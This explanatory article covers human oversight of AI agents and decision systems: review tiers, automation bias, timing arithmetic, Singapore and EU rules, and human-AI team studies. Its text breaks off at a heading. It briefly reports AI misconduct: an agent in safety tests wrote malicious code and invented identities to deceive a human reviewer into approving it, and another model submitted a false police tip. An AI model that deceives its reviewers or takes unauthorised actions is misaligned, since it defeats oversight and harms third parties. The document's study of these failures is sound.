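# Human oversight of AI systems that act at different speeds and stakes

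## What it means for a person to oversee an AI system

Human oversight of an AI system means that people monitor, approve, correct or stop what the system does. For example, a software developer may use a coding agent, a program that writes and runs code on request. The agent asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. The hundredth request of the day interrupts another task, looks much like the earlier ones, and needs one key press. Anthropic, which makes one such agent, writes in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that developers face "dozens or hundreds" of important security decisions a day. It gave this burden as one reason to hand most of the decisions to an automated checker that allows or blocks actions in the developer's place. Developers can still choose to approve actions by hand.

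In a pilot that began in Utah in October 2026, an app from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments. It scans a patient's face, scores the acne, weighs the score against the patient's medical history and picks one of eight creams and gels. For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews each prescription before it goes out, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

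Both people are reviewers who check an AI system's output or action and approve or reject it before anything happens. The developer, though, also wants the job finished. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) identifies this double role as one reason why overseeing an agent is hard. The user has to pursue a goal with the system while judging whether each step toward that goal is safe.

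A language model only produces text, but it becomes an AI agent when the software around it turns that text into actions, such as a database query, an edit to a file or a message to another agent. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, describe such a system as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H is the harness (the software that gives the model its tools, memory and permissions), E is the environment the actions affect, and U is the user or institution that delegates the authority to act. The danger of an action depends on all four, so a weak model with an administrator's password can do more damage than a strong one that can only produce text. Testing before release does not remove the need for a reviewer because, as Mitchell and colleagues argue, people want agents for tasks that nobody has spelled out step by step, so nobody can list all the possible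 sequences of actions beforehand.

### Deciding, watching and reviewing afterwards

A person can oversee an AI system by deciding on each action before the system takes it, by watching the system work and being able to interrupt it, or by reviewing what it did afterwards. Engineers often call these human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, uses the same terms. Plainer names are approval before action, live monitoring and review afterwards. The developer and the Utah physician give approval before action. The safety driver in a self-driving test car does live monitoring, and an auditor who reads last month's logs does review afterwards.

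Reading logs counts as oversight only if finding a problem can lead to action. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns et al., 2024) defines oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with the authority to influence its operation or effects. Under this definition, influence includes reversing a faulty decision and adjusting the system to improve later results.

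Human review can shift over time from before an AI system acts to afterwards. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves the Utah app's prescriptions before they go out and can correct a wrong choice before it reaches the patient. The app then sends prescriptions by itself, and a physician reviews them weekly. After another 400 patients, a physician spot-checks at least 10% once a month. In these later stages, a patient can have the wrong cream on their face for days before anyone checks the prescription.

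Utah planned that change in steps, but *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes how it can also happen without a plan. People who approve the work of a system that is usually right gradually stop checking it carefully. And if the system finishes its work in seconds, the approval step becomes a bottleneck, and somebody eventually removes it.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided these positions more finely, into a scale of ten levels, in a model that engineers still commonly refer to.

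| Level | What the computer does | What is left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The whole task |
| 2–4 | Lists the options, shortens the list, or recommends one | Choosing and acting |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation once a person agrees | Approval before action |
| 6 | Allows a fixed time for a veto, then acts | Stopping the action within a cancellation window |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Review afterwards |
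| 8–9 | Acts, and reports only on request or at its own discretion | Review afterwards, if any |
| 10 | Acts without reference to people | Nothing |

A reviewer who does nothing stops the action at level 5 but allows it at level 6. The scale has no level for live monitoring, because it describes one decision at a time and a monitor watches a stream of them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* adapts the scale by adding a level for this case, "bounded autonomy", at which the machine acts freely within limits that a person has set in advance. A person can halt it at any time and later audits a sample of its actions.

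The model of 2000 also separates four stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Each stage can have its own level of automation. A Utah physician may approve the final act, but by then the app has gathered the images, scored the acne and picked the drug. A physician who starts from the app's score therefore reviews much less than the whole decision. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, gives an example from policing. Officers in Durham, England, made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation for a suspect, but they often followed an algorithm's estimate of the risk of reoffending.

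In a debate among human factors researchers, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt the predictive power of such scales and challenge the belief that levels of automation help people design or run highly automated systems. Their doubt about prediction seems fair, because the levels describe exactly who acts when but give no estimate of how many errors a reviewer at level 5 will catch.

### Speed and stakes

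For a reviewer, speed is how fast actions arrive compared with the time a competent person needs to judge one. Stakes are how much harm a wrong action can do, including how hard it is to undo. Speed and stakes can vary independently. Fast work is often routine and slow work often has high stakes, but fast work with high stakes and slow work with low stakes also occur.

A coding agent that overwrites a scratch file acts fast and with low stakes. Anthropic rates that action 0 on a harm scale of 0 to 10. An agent that deletes rows from a production database, the live data a business runs on, acts just as fast, but Anthropic rates that action 7. The person overseeing the agent can receive both commands within minutes, in the same window and with the same approval button.

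Prescriptions come slowly, one patient at a time, and their stakes differ as well. Nolla's chief executive, who has an interest in the matter, argues that acne creams carry little risk. The most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and pharmacies already sell some of the drugs over the counter. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the company's clinicians handle all non-topical medications. This is a simple case of escalation, which means passing an action to a person for a decision.

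In another Utah pilot, where the work is slow and the stakes are high, an AI agent from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Both figures are two and a half times those for the acne app, even though a renewal repeats a choice a doctor has already made.

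### What a reviewer needs

A person in any of these positions may still fail to prevent harm. Sterz and colleagues name four conditions for effective oversight. The reviewer must be able to change what happens (causal power), know enough to see what needs changing (epistemic access), control their own attention and actions (self-control), and want to reduce the risk (fitting intentions). In practice, a reviewer needs authority, information, competence, time, attention and motivation. Competence and time are not separate conditions because they matter through their effects on the other four. A skilled reviewer notices more and uses the available controls better, while a reviewer with only a split second may be unable to intervene.

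Having enough time to review is the easiest condition to check with arithmetic. If an agent makes 1,000 file edits an hour, its reviewer has 3.6 seconds for each. A reviewer who needs 30 seconds per edit can check only 120 of them in that hour. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for when agents act faster than their reviewers can check. It can go unnoticed for a long time because reviewers keep approving actions and nothing has gone wrong yet.

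The information an overseer needs is the evidence that would expose a fault, and a reviewer can do a lot of checking without obtaining it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents whose work contained hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have revealed a silent defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed level across tasks while their success at finding defects varied widely, so asking reviewers how sure they feel is a poor test of oversight.

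The problem in the Basque Country was competence. EDPS recounts that judges and police officers there received risk scores for domestic violence cases, often without enough training to interpret them. In Poland, advisers at job centres lacked authority in practice. From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories of support. The advisers had the formal power to overrule it, but they had excessive workloads and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade it. In its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), EDPS asks organisations to set a maximum workload per shift and give operators a formal right to halt the entire system without fear of reprisal.

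The best-known failure of attention happened in Arizona in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was watching a television show on a phone. US accident investigators also faulted Uber for a design that did too little to detect and limit such distraction. That finding is consistent with the argument by Sterz and colleagues that oversight is ineffective when the job is so dull that a normal person's mind will inevitably wander. Australia's Robodebt scheme involved a failure of motivation. The scheme matched tax records against the incomes that welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices for the differences. Staff had the power and the understanding to stop a wrong notice, but their targets rewarded the number of notices issued, and many employees processed them without proper review. Designers have some influence over motivation too. *Design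 Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on research into job design to argue that a satisfying, meaningful role makes the right intentions more likely, though it cannot rule out bad ones.

Sterz and colleagues argue that a reviewer is morally responsible for an outcome only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. In the Utah acne pilot, no person writes the prescriptions, but each carries a clinician's name. Once the app starts sending prescriptions before anyone reads them, a clinician may have no chance to stop a bad one issued in their name.

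### How reviewers go wrong, and two measures of how well they do

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. EDPS describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, regardless of how experienced they were.

People become worse at detecting rare events when they watch for them for a long time, an effect called vigilance decrement. A guard watching an empty car park on a screen is more likely to miss an intruder in the second hour than in the first ten minutes.

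Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something they have seen many times. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it in developers, who stop paying close attention to what they approve after enough permission prompts. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's article announcing the automated checker as the new default.

In each case the person fails to stop a wrong action, but the remedies differ. Shorter shifts may help the guard but would do little for a radiologist who trusts a wrong suggestion in the first minute of the day.

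The catch rate is the share of wrong or dangerous actions that a reviewer or automated checker stops. If an agent proposes 20 dangerous commands and the reviewer blocks 15, the catch rate is 75%. A false alarm is a harmless action that a reviewer or checker flags or blocks, as when a bank freezes a customer's card over an ordinary holiday purchase. Neither the catch rate nor the number of false alarms means much alone. For example, a reviewer who blocks everything has a perfect catch rate but lets no work through.

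### Bainbridge's irony

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a central difficulty with human oversight long before AI agents existed. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discusses chemical plants, power stations and flight decks, she observed that designers who regard the human operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator usually has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

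Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. An operator who once ran a plant smoothly by hand may be a beginner again after a long period of only monitoring it. Operators also find it harder to recall knowledge they rarely use. Manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant's current state, but someone who must step in suddenly has very little information to act on. Operators have to take over when something has gone wrong, so the task is harder than usual and requires more skill than average, even though they have had less practice.

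Watching an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cited experiments by Mackworth in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. The operator must also judge whether the computer's decisions are right, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task" because the plant uses a computer precisely where it makes better decisions than the operator does.

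She concluded that the most successful automated systems, those that rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training that person. She suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, or practice on a simulator where that is impractical. She saw no useful role for an operator in failures that unfold within seconds. In her view, a process that can fail that quickly needs a reliable automatic response, and nobody should build it if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

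Bainbridge's paper argues from industrial experience and reports no experiment of its own. One part of the argument fits AI agents less well. The "impossible task" arises when engineers can fully specify the right decision, so that a computer applies the rules faster and more exactly than any person could check. But what a coding agent should produce depends on what its user wanted, and the user is often the best judge of that. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* makes the related point that automatic tests compare software with a stated requirement, and only the people who own the requirement can decide whether it was the right one.

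Bainbridge's argument about practice may apply more strongly to overseeing AI. She worried that the operators of her day relied on skills they had gained through years of manual work, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. Mitchell and colleagues gather early evidence that heavy use of AI erodes the skills needed for oversight, and add that people who learn a task with an agent's help may never acquire them. They also report that even experienced developers rely too heavily on an agent when it writes in a programming language that is new to them.

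## Sorting actions and choosing when a person reviews them

Reviewers have limited time and skill, so the designer of an oversight process must first decide which actions a person should see, and when. Asking people to approve everything is expensive. Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites a figure from the consultancy McKinsey in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*. Human oversight accounted for 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent, while use of the AI model accounted for 20 to 25%. Pan expects the figures to differ for other workflows, but a company with similar costs has a strong reason to save its reviewers for actions where they can prevent real harm.

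### Five properties of an action

A designer can sort actions by how much harm a wrong one could do, whether anyone can reverse it, whom it affects, how soon the harm becomes permanent, and how uncertain the action is.

Estimates of an action's harm should reflect a plausible bad case, because the usual case is nearly always harmless. A payment agent may pay the right supplier 999 times in 1,000 and send a large sum to a stranger the other time.

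An action is reversible if people can restore the earlier state with reasonable effort and expense. A company can restore an edited file from its version history, but it cannot unsend an email that a customer has read. Some actions look reversible but are not. SC Media's *The API was built for applications* describes a man in Melbourne who asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The gym's booking system did not check who was entitled to cancel a reservation, so the assistant cancelled the place of the person ahead of him. He moved from fourth to third, and the assistant could not undo the cancellation.

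The man had chosen to use an agent and could accept the risk that it would botch his own booking, but the other gym member had accepted no such risk. People outside the company or household that runs an agent also cannot watch it work, so they may learn of a mistake only after it has hurt them.

Harm becomes permanent at different speeds. A leaked password can cause damage within seconds. A company can usually recover a deleted database row until the last backup that contains it expires, which may be weeks later.

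Uncertainty covers doubt about whether an action is right and about what it will do. Paying a supplier that the company has paid every month for years is less uncertain than sending the same sum to a new account. When nobody knows how harmful a new kind of action could be, the cautious choice is to treat it as high-stakes until people have some experience with it. Reviewers can disagree about how risky an action is, so written criteria need worked examples.

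Pan's list consists of customer impact, value at risk, reversibility and uncertainty. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* uses only impact and reversibility. Neither list includes time, even though time determines whether a later review can still help.

### Comparing review time with the time left

Reviewing an action afterwards prevents lasting harm only if the reviewer finishes early enough. Let W be how long the action waits before a reviewer opens it, J how long a competent reviewer needs to judge it, U how long it takes to undo, and T the time from the action until its harm is permanent. Review afterwards can work when

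W + J + U < T

How long an action waits for review often matters more than how long the review takes. A reviewer may need three minutes to judge a refund, but if they open the list of refunds once a week, W can be seven days. A weekly review, as in the second stage of the Utah acne pilot, may be soon enough for a skin cream but would be too late for a drug that could cause lasting damage in two days.

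If the harm would become permanent before a reviewer could stop it, the action should wait for approval. Requiring approval takes reviewer time and delays every action by W + J, including the harmless ones. Work also stops when no reviewer is available, so AWS recommends a time limit, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back to a safe default, which for a payment is usually not to pay.

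Approval also fails if the agent can mislead the reviewer. SC Media reports that agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 122 runs in safety tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. In the most serious case, an agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to persuade a human reviewer to approve it.

A cancellation window delays each action by a fixed time and takes no reviewer time unless someone chooses to look. The window has to be longer than W + J, or the action will go ahead before a reviewer has had enough time to judge it.

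Live monitoring takes a person's attention for as long as the system runs, and attention declines when little happens. It makes most sense when the danger comes from a sequence of steps and the person can interrupt before the harm is permanent. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a report on managing the risks of AI agents, give the example of OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites. Its "watch mode" requires the user to supervise actively on sensitive sites such as email. The report also cites Anthropic measurements suggesting that experienced users let agents act without approval more often but also interrupt them more often, which looks like a move from approval towards live monitoring.

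Reviewing actions afterwards usually takes the least of a person's time, because they can check a batch or a sample when it is convenient. Any harm happens before the review, but waiting for approval can also do harm. Documentation for a security tool from rfxn gives the example of blocking an internet address that an attacker may be using. The block affects only that address and an operator can remove it with one command, while a delay gives the attacker more time to act. The tool therefore checks the address against lists of known safe ones, applies the block and then notifies the operator.

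Some actions can neither wait for a reviewer nor leave time for a correction. Only limits set in advance, including automatic stops, help with these. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes a "behavioral envelope", a written specification of what an application built around agents may do. Software outside the agents enforces it, so safety does not depend on the agents choosing to follow it. The specification can also include checkpoints where the application pauses for a person. Limits take work to write and update, and tight ones block legitimate actions. A harmful action that the limits allow will go through, because nobody reviews the individual actions within them.

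### An example with 2,000 actions a day

Suppose a company's AI agent takes 2,000 actions a day. It makes 1,900 reversible edits to internal records, sends 80 messages to customers, issues 18 refunds of up to $50 each, and makes 2 large payments to suppliers. The company and all its figures are invented.

| Action | Number per day | Likely harm if wrong | Who bears it | Can the company reverse it? | Time until harm is permanent | Form of review |
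|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal edits | 1,900 | Small | Staff | Yes, from version history | Days or weeks | Limits set in advance, with a sample reviewed afterwards |
| Messages to customers | 80 | Small to moderate | Customers | No, it can only send a correction | Seconds after the customer reads it | Cancellation window, or approval for sensitive messages |
| Small refunds | 18 | Small | The company | Yes, until the evening | Hours | Limits set in advance, then review the same day |
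| Large payments | 2 | Large | The company | Rarely | Minutes | Approval before action |

If a reviewer needs 30 seconds for an edit, 2 minutes for a message, 3 minutes for a refund and 30 minutes for a payment, approving everything would take more than 20 hours a day. The edits alone would take nearly 16 hours, although they carry the least risk. If the company lets the edits through without approval and has someone check 5% of them afterwards, the total falls to about 5 hours and 20 minutes, which one person can manage.

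The messages are the hardest to sort. Once a customer has read one, the company can only apologize for a mistake. But most messages are too minor to hold for approval, and a 30-minute cancellation window may be enough. Over an eight-hour day, a message arrives every six minutes on average. A reviewer who opens the queue every 20 minutes will find three or four messages and can read them all before any goes out. If the reviewer leaves for an hour, about five messages go out unreviewed. The company should therefore require approval for messages that make a promise or contain personal data.

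The payment provider sends refunds out in the evening, so a reviewer who checks the list at the end of the working day can still stop a wrong one. That check would be too late for a supplier payment, because the recipient may move the money within minutes. Stopping wrong supplier payments before they go out is worth two half-hour reviews a day. Each approval should also apply only to one exact payment. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* describes finance chiefs who tie each approval to the amount, recipient and account, so that an agent cannot alter the payment afterwards.

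### How sorting fails

The same technical step can be harmless or serious depending on its target. Submitting a web form on a test page is routine, but in July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic disclosed in October that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, and it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

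A rule that classed every form submission as low-risk would have allowed this one. A later review found it, but a believable false tip could have misdirected detectives long before then.

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources on how agents get permission to act. They argue that software should decide whether to allow an action each time an agent tries to use a tool, instead of trusting the agent once at the start. The decision should depend on who requested the task, what that person delegated, the operation, its target and its inputs. It should also depend on what prompted the action, since a web page or an email can contain instructions that the user never gave.

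In the invented company, correcting a typing error in meeting notes and changing a supplier's bank details both count as internal edits. But the second edit could send the next large payment to a fraudster. The person approving that payment might see the right supplier name and amount and miss the new account number. Edits to bank details should therefore need approval, even though the company can technically reverse them. The same PYMNTS article warns against one agent that can create suppliers, approve invoices and release payments. Companies have long divided these jobs between people so that nobody can complete a fraud alone.

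Small actions can also add up to a large one. A $50 refund needs no approval, but a faulty agent that issued 1,000 of them before the evening check could pay out $50,000. A dishonest customer might also split one large claim into many small ones. A limit on the size of each refund would not prevent either problem, so the company also needs limits on the total refunded per customer and per day, counted across all its agents. A checker that looks at one action at a time can enforce these limits only if it keeps a record of earlier actions. Surapani and colleagues list limits on accumulated actions among the main problems that existing systems have not solved.

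Even a well-chosen limit works only if the software enforces it. SC Media describes a trading platform that shows an order limit on the screen while its server accepts larger orders. A person using the screen may never notice the gap, but an agent that sends orders directly to the server can find it quickly.

The classes can also go out of date. When Pan asked a senior banker whether a bank could adjust an agent's authority immediately when circumstances changed, the banker called it a difficult question that needed more analysis. In the meantime, someone has to recheck the classes whenever an agent gets a new tool or task.

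### Tiers in official frameworks

The report on AI agents by Bengio and colleagues accompanies the 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research priorities. It starts from the view that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends that people make decisions at defined points, chosen according to the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Developers may relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable.

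Bengio and colleagues also describe Singapore's national governance framework for AI, which asks organisations to require human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour and cases the user has marked out. Including outlier behaviour is useful because it covers actions that nobody thought to classify. If the agent in the invented company suddenly issued 60 refunds in a morning, each might be within the limits, but a person should still review them.

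AWS sorts actions into three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions run without human involvement, medium-risk actions go ahead while an operator receives a notice, and high-risk or irreversible actions need approval. Before actions reach the reviewer, an automated filter removes those that break a policy, so the reviewer sees mainly ambiguous cases.

In July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a more detailed scheme for finance called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). MAS developed it with companies including HSBC, JPMorganChase, Mastercard and Visa. Fintech News Singapore lists payments, trading orders, credit approvals and insurance claims among the actions SAFR is meant for. Before an agent acts, software checks its identity, its authority and the risk limits that apply. According to PYMNTS's *Your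 Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*, every proposed action then gets one of four outcomes: it runs automatically, runs with a flag for review, pauses for a person's approval, or is refused.

Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) reports that companies have already used SAFR for routine payments within preset mandates. A bank can have the agent produce a record of each proposed action, or install a gateway that intercepts the agent's requests to other systems. The gateway seems safer for sorting because it can examine the request itself instead of relying on the agent's description.

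Neither AWS's three tiers nor SAFR's four outcomes include a cancellation window. A company that follows either scheme would have to hold an ordinary customer message until someone approved it, or send it at once and review it later. Adding a cancellation window would be a simple improvement for messages like those in the example.

SAFR is voluntary. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect. MAS set out those expectations in separate guidelines on AI risk, issued on 7 October 2026 for all financial institutions. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that basic policies are enough for uses such as proofreading emails or summarising internal meeting notes. AI that decides on credit or insurance needs stricter controls, and the risk assessment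 must consider how much autonomy the system has.

The guidelines take effect in two stages. Requirements for governance and risk management start on 7 October 2027 and, according to Digital Policy Alert, those for controls over an AI system's life cycle start on 7 October 2028. The life-cycle controls include human oversight, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. MAS also plans to consult the industry in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance. The dates are binding, but the guidelines' expectations are much more general than the detailed scheme, which Singapore's banks may ignore.

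### The legal minimum in the EU

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the companies that develop high-risk AI systems (providers) to design the systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use and can disregard or override their output. Article 26(2) requires the organisations that use the systems (deployers) to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It does not mention time, though "support" could be read to include it.

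These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, only days before many of them were due to start. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit assessment, education and law enforcement
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, toys and lifts

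A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date generally falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The amendment also softened a general duty to train staff in using AI, but the competence and training requirements of Article 26(2) remain, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026).

The example company's agent would probably fall outside Article 14, because internal edits, customer messages, refunds and supplier payments are not in themselves high-risk uses under the Act. That could change if the company also used the agent to screen job applicants. Even then, the Act would let the company and its supplier largely decide which actions to review and when.

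Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, with some exceptions. Having an employee approve each decision may not be enough to comply. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, discuss a ruling by the EU's highest court on SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The court held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it decisively when granting or refusing a loan. This is so even if an employee of the lender has the formal power to decide otherwise.

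Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could meet the AI Act's oversight duties and still make an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. They add that the law is unclear about how much human involvement is enough, and that an outsider can hardly ever prove that a person really made the decision.

Laux and Ruschemeier's main criticism concerns automation bias, which Article 14 of the EU AI Act mentions by name. Providers must enable reviewers to "remain aware" of their tendency to rely too much on the system, but awareness may not be enough to resist it. Fatigue, workload, task complexity and screen design all contribute to the bias. A provider could treat a warning in the manual as compliance, even though the warning changes none of these factors. The provider controls the screen design, but the deployer sets the workload. The Act places the explicit duty only on the provider,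 though Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers plausibly share it through Article 26(2).

The rules on which systems count as high-risk also assume that human review works. A provider can sometimes declare that a system listed in Annex III is not high-risk, for instance because it is not meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper human review. If the reviewer simply follows the system's suggestion, the exemption depends on a check that does not work, and Article 14 still does not apply.

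Enforcement is also difficult. One wrong approval rarely proves automation bias, because a careful reviewer can also make a mistake. An expert would need to examine a series of decisions and could check their time stamps for signs of inattention. AWS recommends logging the reviewer, the reason and the time of every decision, which would help provide that evidence.

Sometimes people cannot agree on which decision would have been right. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose provider considers it unfair if a minority group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. If the system selects 3 of 10 women and 4 of 10 men for interview, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system fails the provider's test. But the employer may still judge the process fair, and a court applying EU discrimination law would not have to follow the provider's threshold.

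Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that will accompany the Act to refer to current research on automation bias. Testing each oversight arrangement directly for the bias may be the most reliable approach, but they doubt that lawmakers will require such expensive testing for every high-risk system. They also warn that a provider that worries only about automation bias could design a system that encourages reviewers to reject good recommendations, and that some of the harm would fall on the people affected by those decisions.

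## Reviewing slow decisions with high stakes

A large payment, a bail decision or a cancer diagnosis can usually wait while a person considers it. In many such cases, an AI system makes a recommendation and a person makes the final decision. Careful review takes a lot of time, so an organisation should know whether it improves decisions. People who review AI recommendations often make less accurate decisions on average than the AI system would alone, but in some workplaces they have caught serious errors.

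### How human-AI teams perform on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did a task alone, how well an AI system did it alone, and how well people did it with the system's help. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as a reviewer does when approving an action.

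The researchers expressed each difference as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two average scores divided by their standard deviation (a measure of how much the scores vary), with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64). But they did worse than whichever did better alone in the same experiment, the people or the AI system (g = -0.23, 95% confidence interval -0.39 to -0.07). So the AI systems helped people, but using only the stronger of the two would have worked better on average.

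How well people and AI systems performed together depended heavily on which was stronger alone. When people alone beat the AI system, the team beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI system alone beat people, the team did worse than the AI system (g = -0.54). One group of researchers ran the same experiment with different tasks, using AI advice that was 73% accurate each time. The advice raised people's accuracy at spotting fake hotel reviews from 55% to 69%, still below the AI's own accuracy. In classifying birds, it raised their accuracy from 81% to 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the advice.

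In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone updated their analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, this time covering only generative AI, such as language models. The update drew on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = -0.35). The second comparison has much less evidence behind it, because only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects had a result for AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage.

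Peer-reviewed studies take time to appear, so many of the models in the update are probably weaker than today's. As models improve, AI alone will probably outperform people on more tasks, and giving a person the final decision has tended to lower performance on such tasks.

The comparison with whichever did better, the person or the AI system, is also demanding. The researchers knew after each experiment which that was, but a hospital choosing between them may not know beforehand.

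### Weighing errors by the harm they do

A measure of average accuracy counts every mistake equally, but people review high-stakes decisions because some mistakes are much worse than others. Let e be the share of AI recommendations that are wrong, c the reviewer's catch rate, and f the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Let H be the harm from an uncaught error and K the harm from a wrongful override. If the reviewer replaces each error they catch with the right decision, review reduces total harm when

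e × c × H > (1 − e) × f × K

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors corrects 30 of them. If the same reviewer overturns 4% of the 950 correct recommendations, that adds 38 new mistakes. Review therefore reduces the number of correct decisions from 950 to 942. But if an uncaught error does ten times as much harm as a wrongful override, the reviewer prevents 300 units of harm and causes 38.

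Now suppose that a better AI system makes only 5 errors in 1,000. The same reviewer catches 3 of them and wrongly overturns about 40 correct recommendations. The review prevents 30 units of harm but causes 40, even before counting the reviewer's time. A useful reviewer may therefore need to become more selective as the AI system improves.

### Risk scores in bail hearings

Bail decisions have high stakes because a judge can release someone who goes on to commit a crime or detain someone who would have caused no trouble. Many US courts give judges a risk score, an algorithm's estimate of how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial.

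Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, tested how 554 people without legal training used such scores. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated the chance that each would break the terms of release. The researchers randomly chose who also saw the algorithm's estimate. They already knew what each defendant had done, so they could score every prediction as

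1 − (p − o)²

where p is the predicted probability and o is 1 if the defendant broke the terms and 0 if not.

People without the algorithm scored 0.756 on average, barely above the 0.75 that someone would score by always answering 50%. People who saw its estimate averaged 0.786, and the algorithm alone averaged 0.807. If an estimate of at least 50% counts as a prediction of trouble, people without the algorithm wrongly predicted trouble for 17.7% of defendants who caused none, compared with 14.8% for people who saw its estimate and 10.1% for the algorithm alone. More confident participants tended to do worse.

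When the algorithm's score was higher than people's own estimates, it raised their predictions about 26% more for black defendants than for white defendants. A reviewer can therefore add bias to a decision even when the algorithm does not use race as an input.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a different result from a trial in real bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. The researchers randomly chose the hearings in which the judge received an algorithm's recommendation on whether to require cash bail. Receiving the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with the algorithm from about 70% of cases to about 75%, but did not change the rate of wrong decisions.

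The algorithm alone tended to do worse than the judge, mainly because it recommended cash bail for more people who would have caused no trouble. Nobody can observe what a person held on cash bail would have done if released, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how the algorithm would have performed alone. The range was still narrow enough to show that the algorithm would have made more errors than the judge in predicting missed court dates and violent crime.

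The two studies differ in what the human knew. Green and Chen's participants saw the five facts that the algorithm used, plus the defendant's race and gender, so they had little useful information beyond what the algorithm used. The judge had experience and may also have learned things at the hearing that the algorithm did not use.

### Wrong advice in medicine

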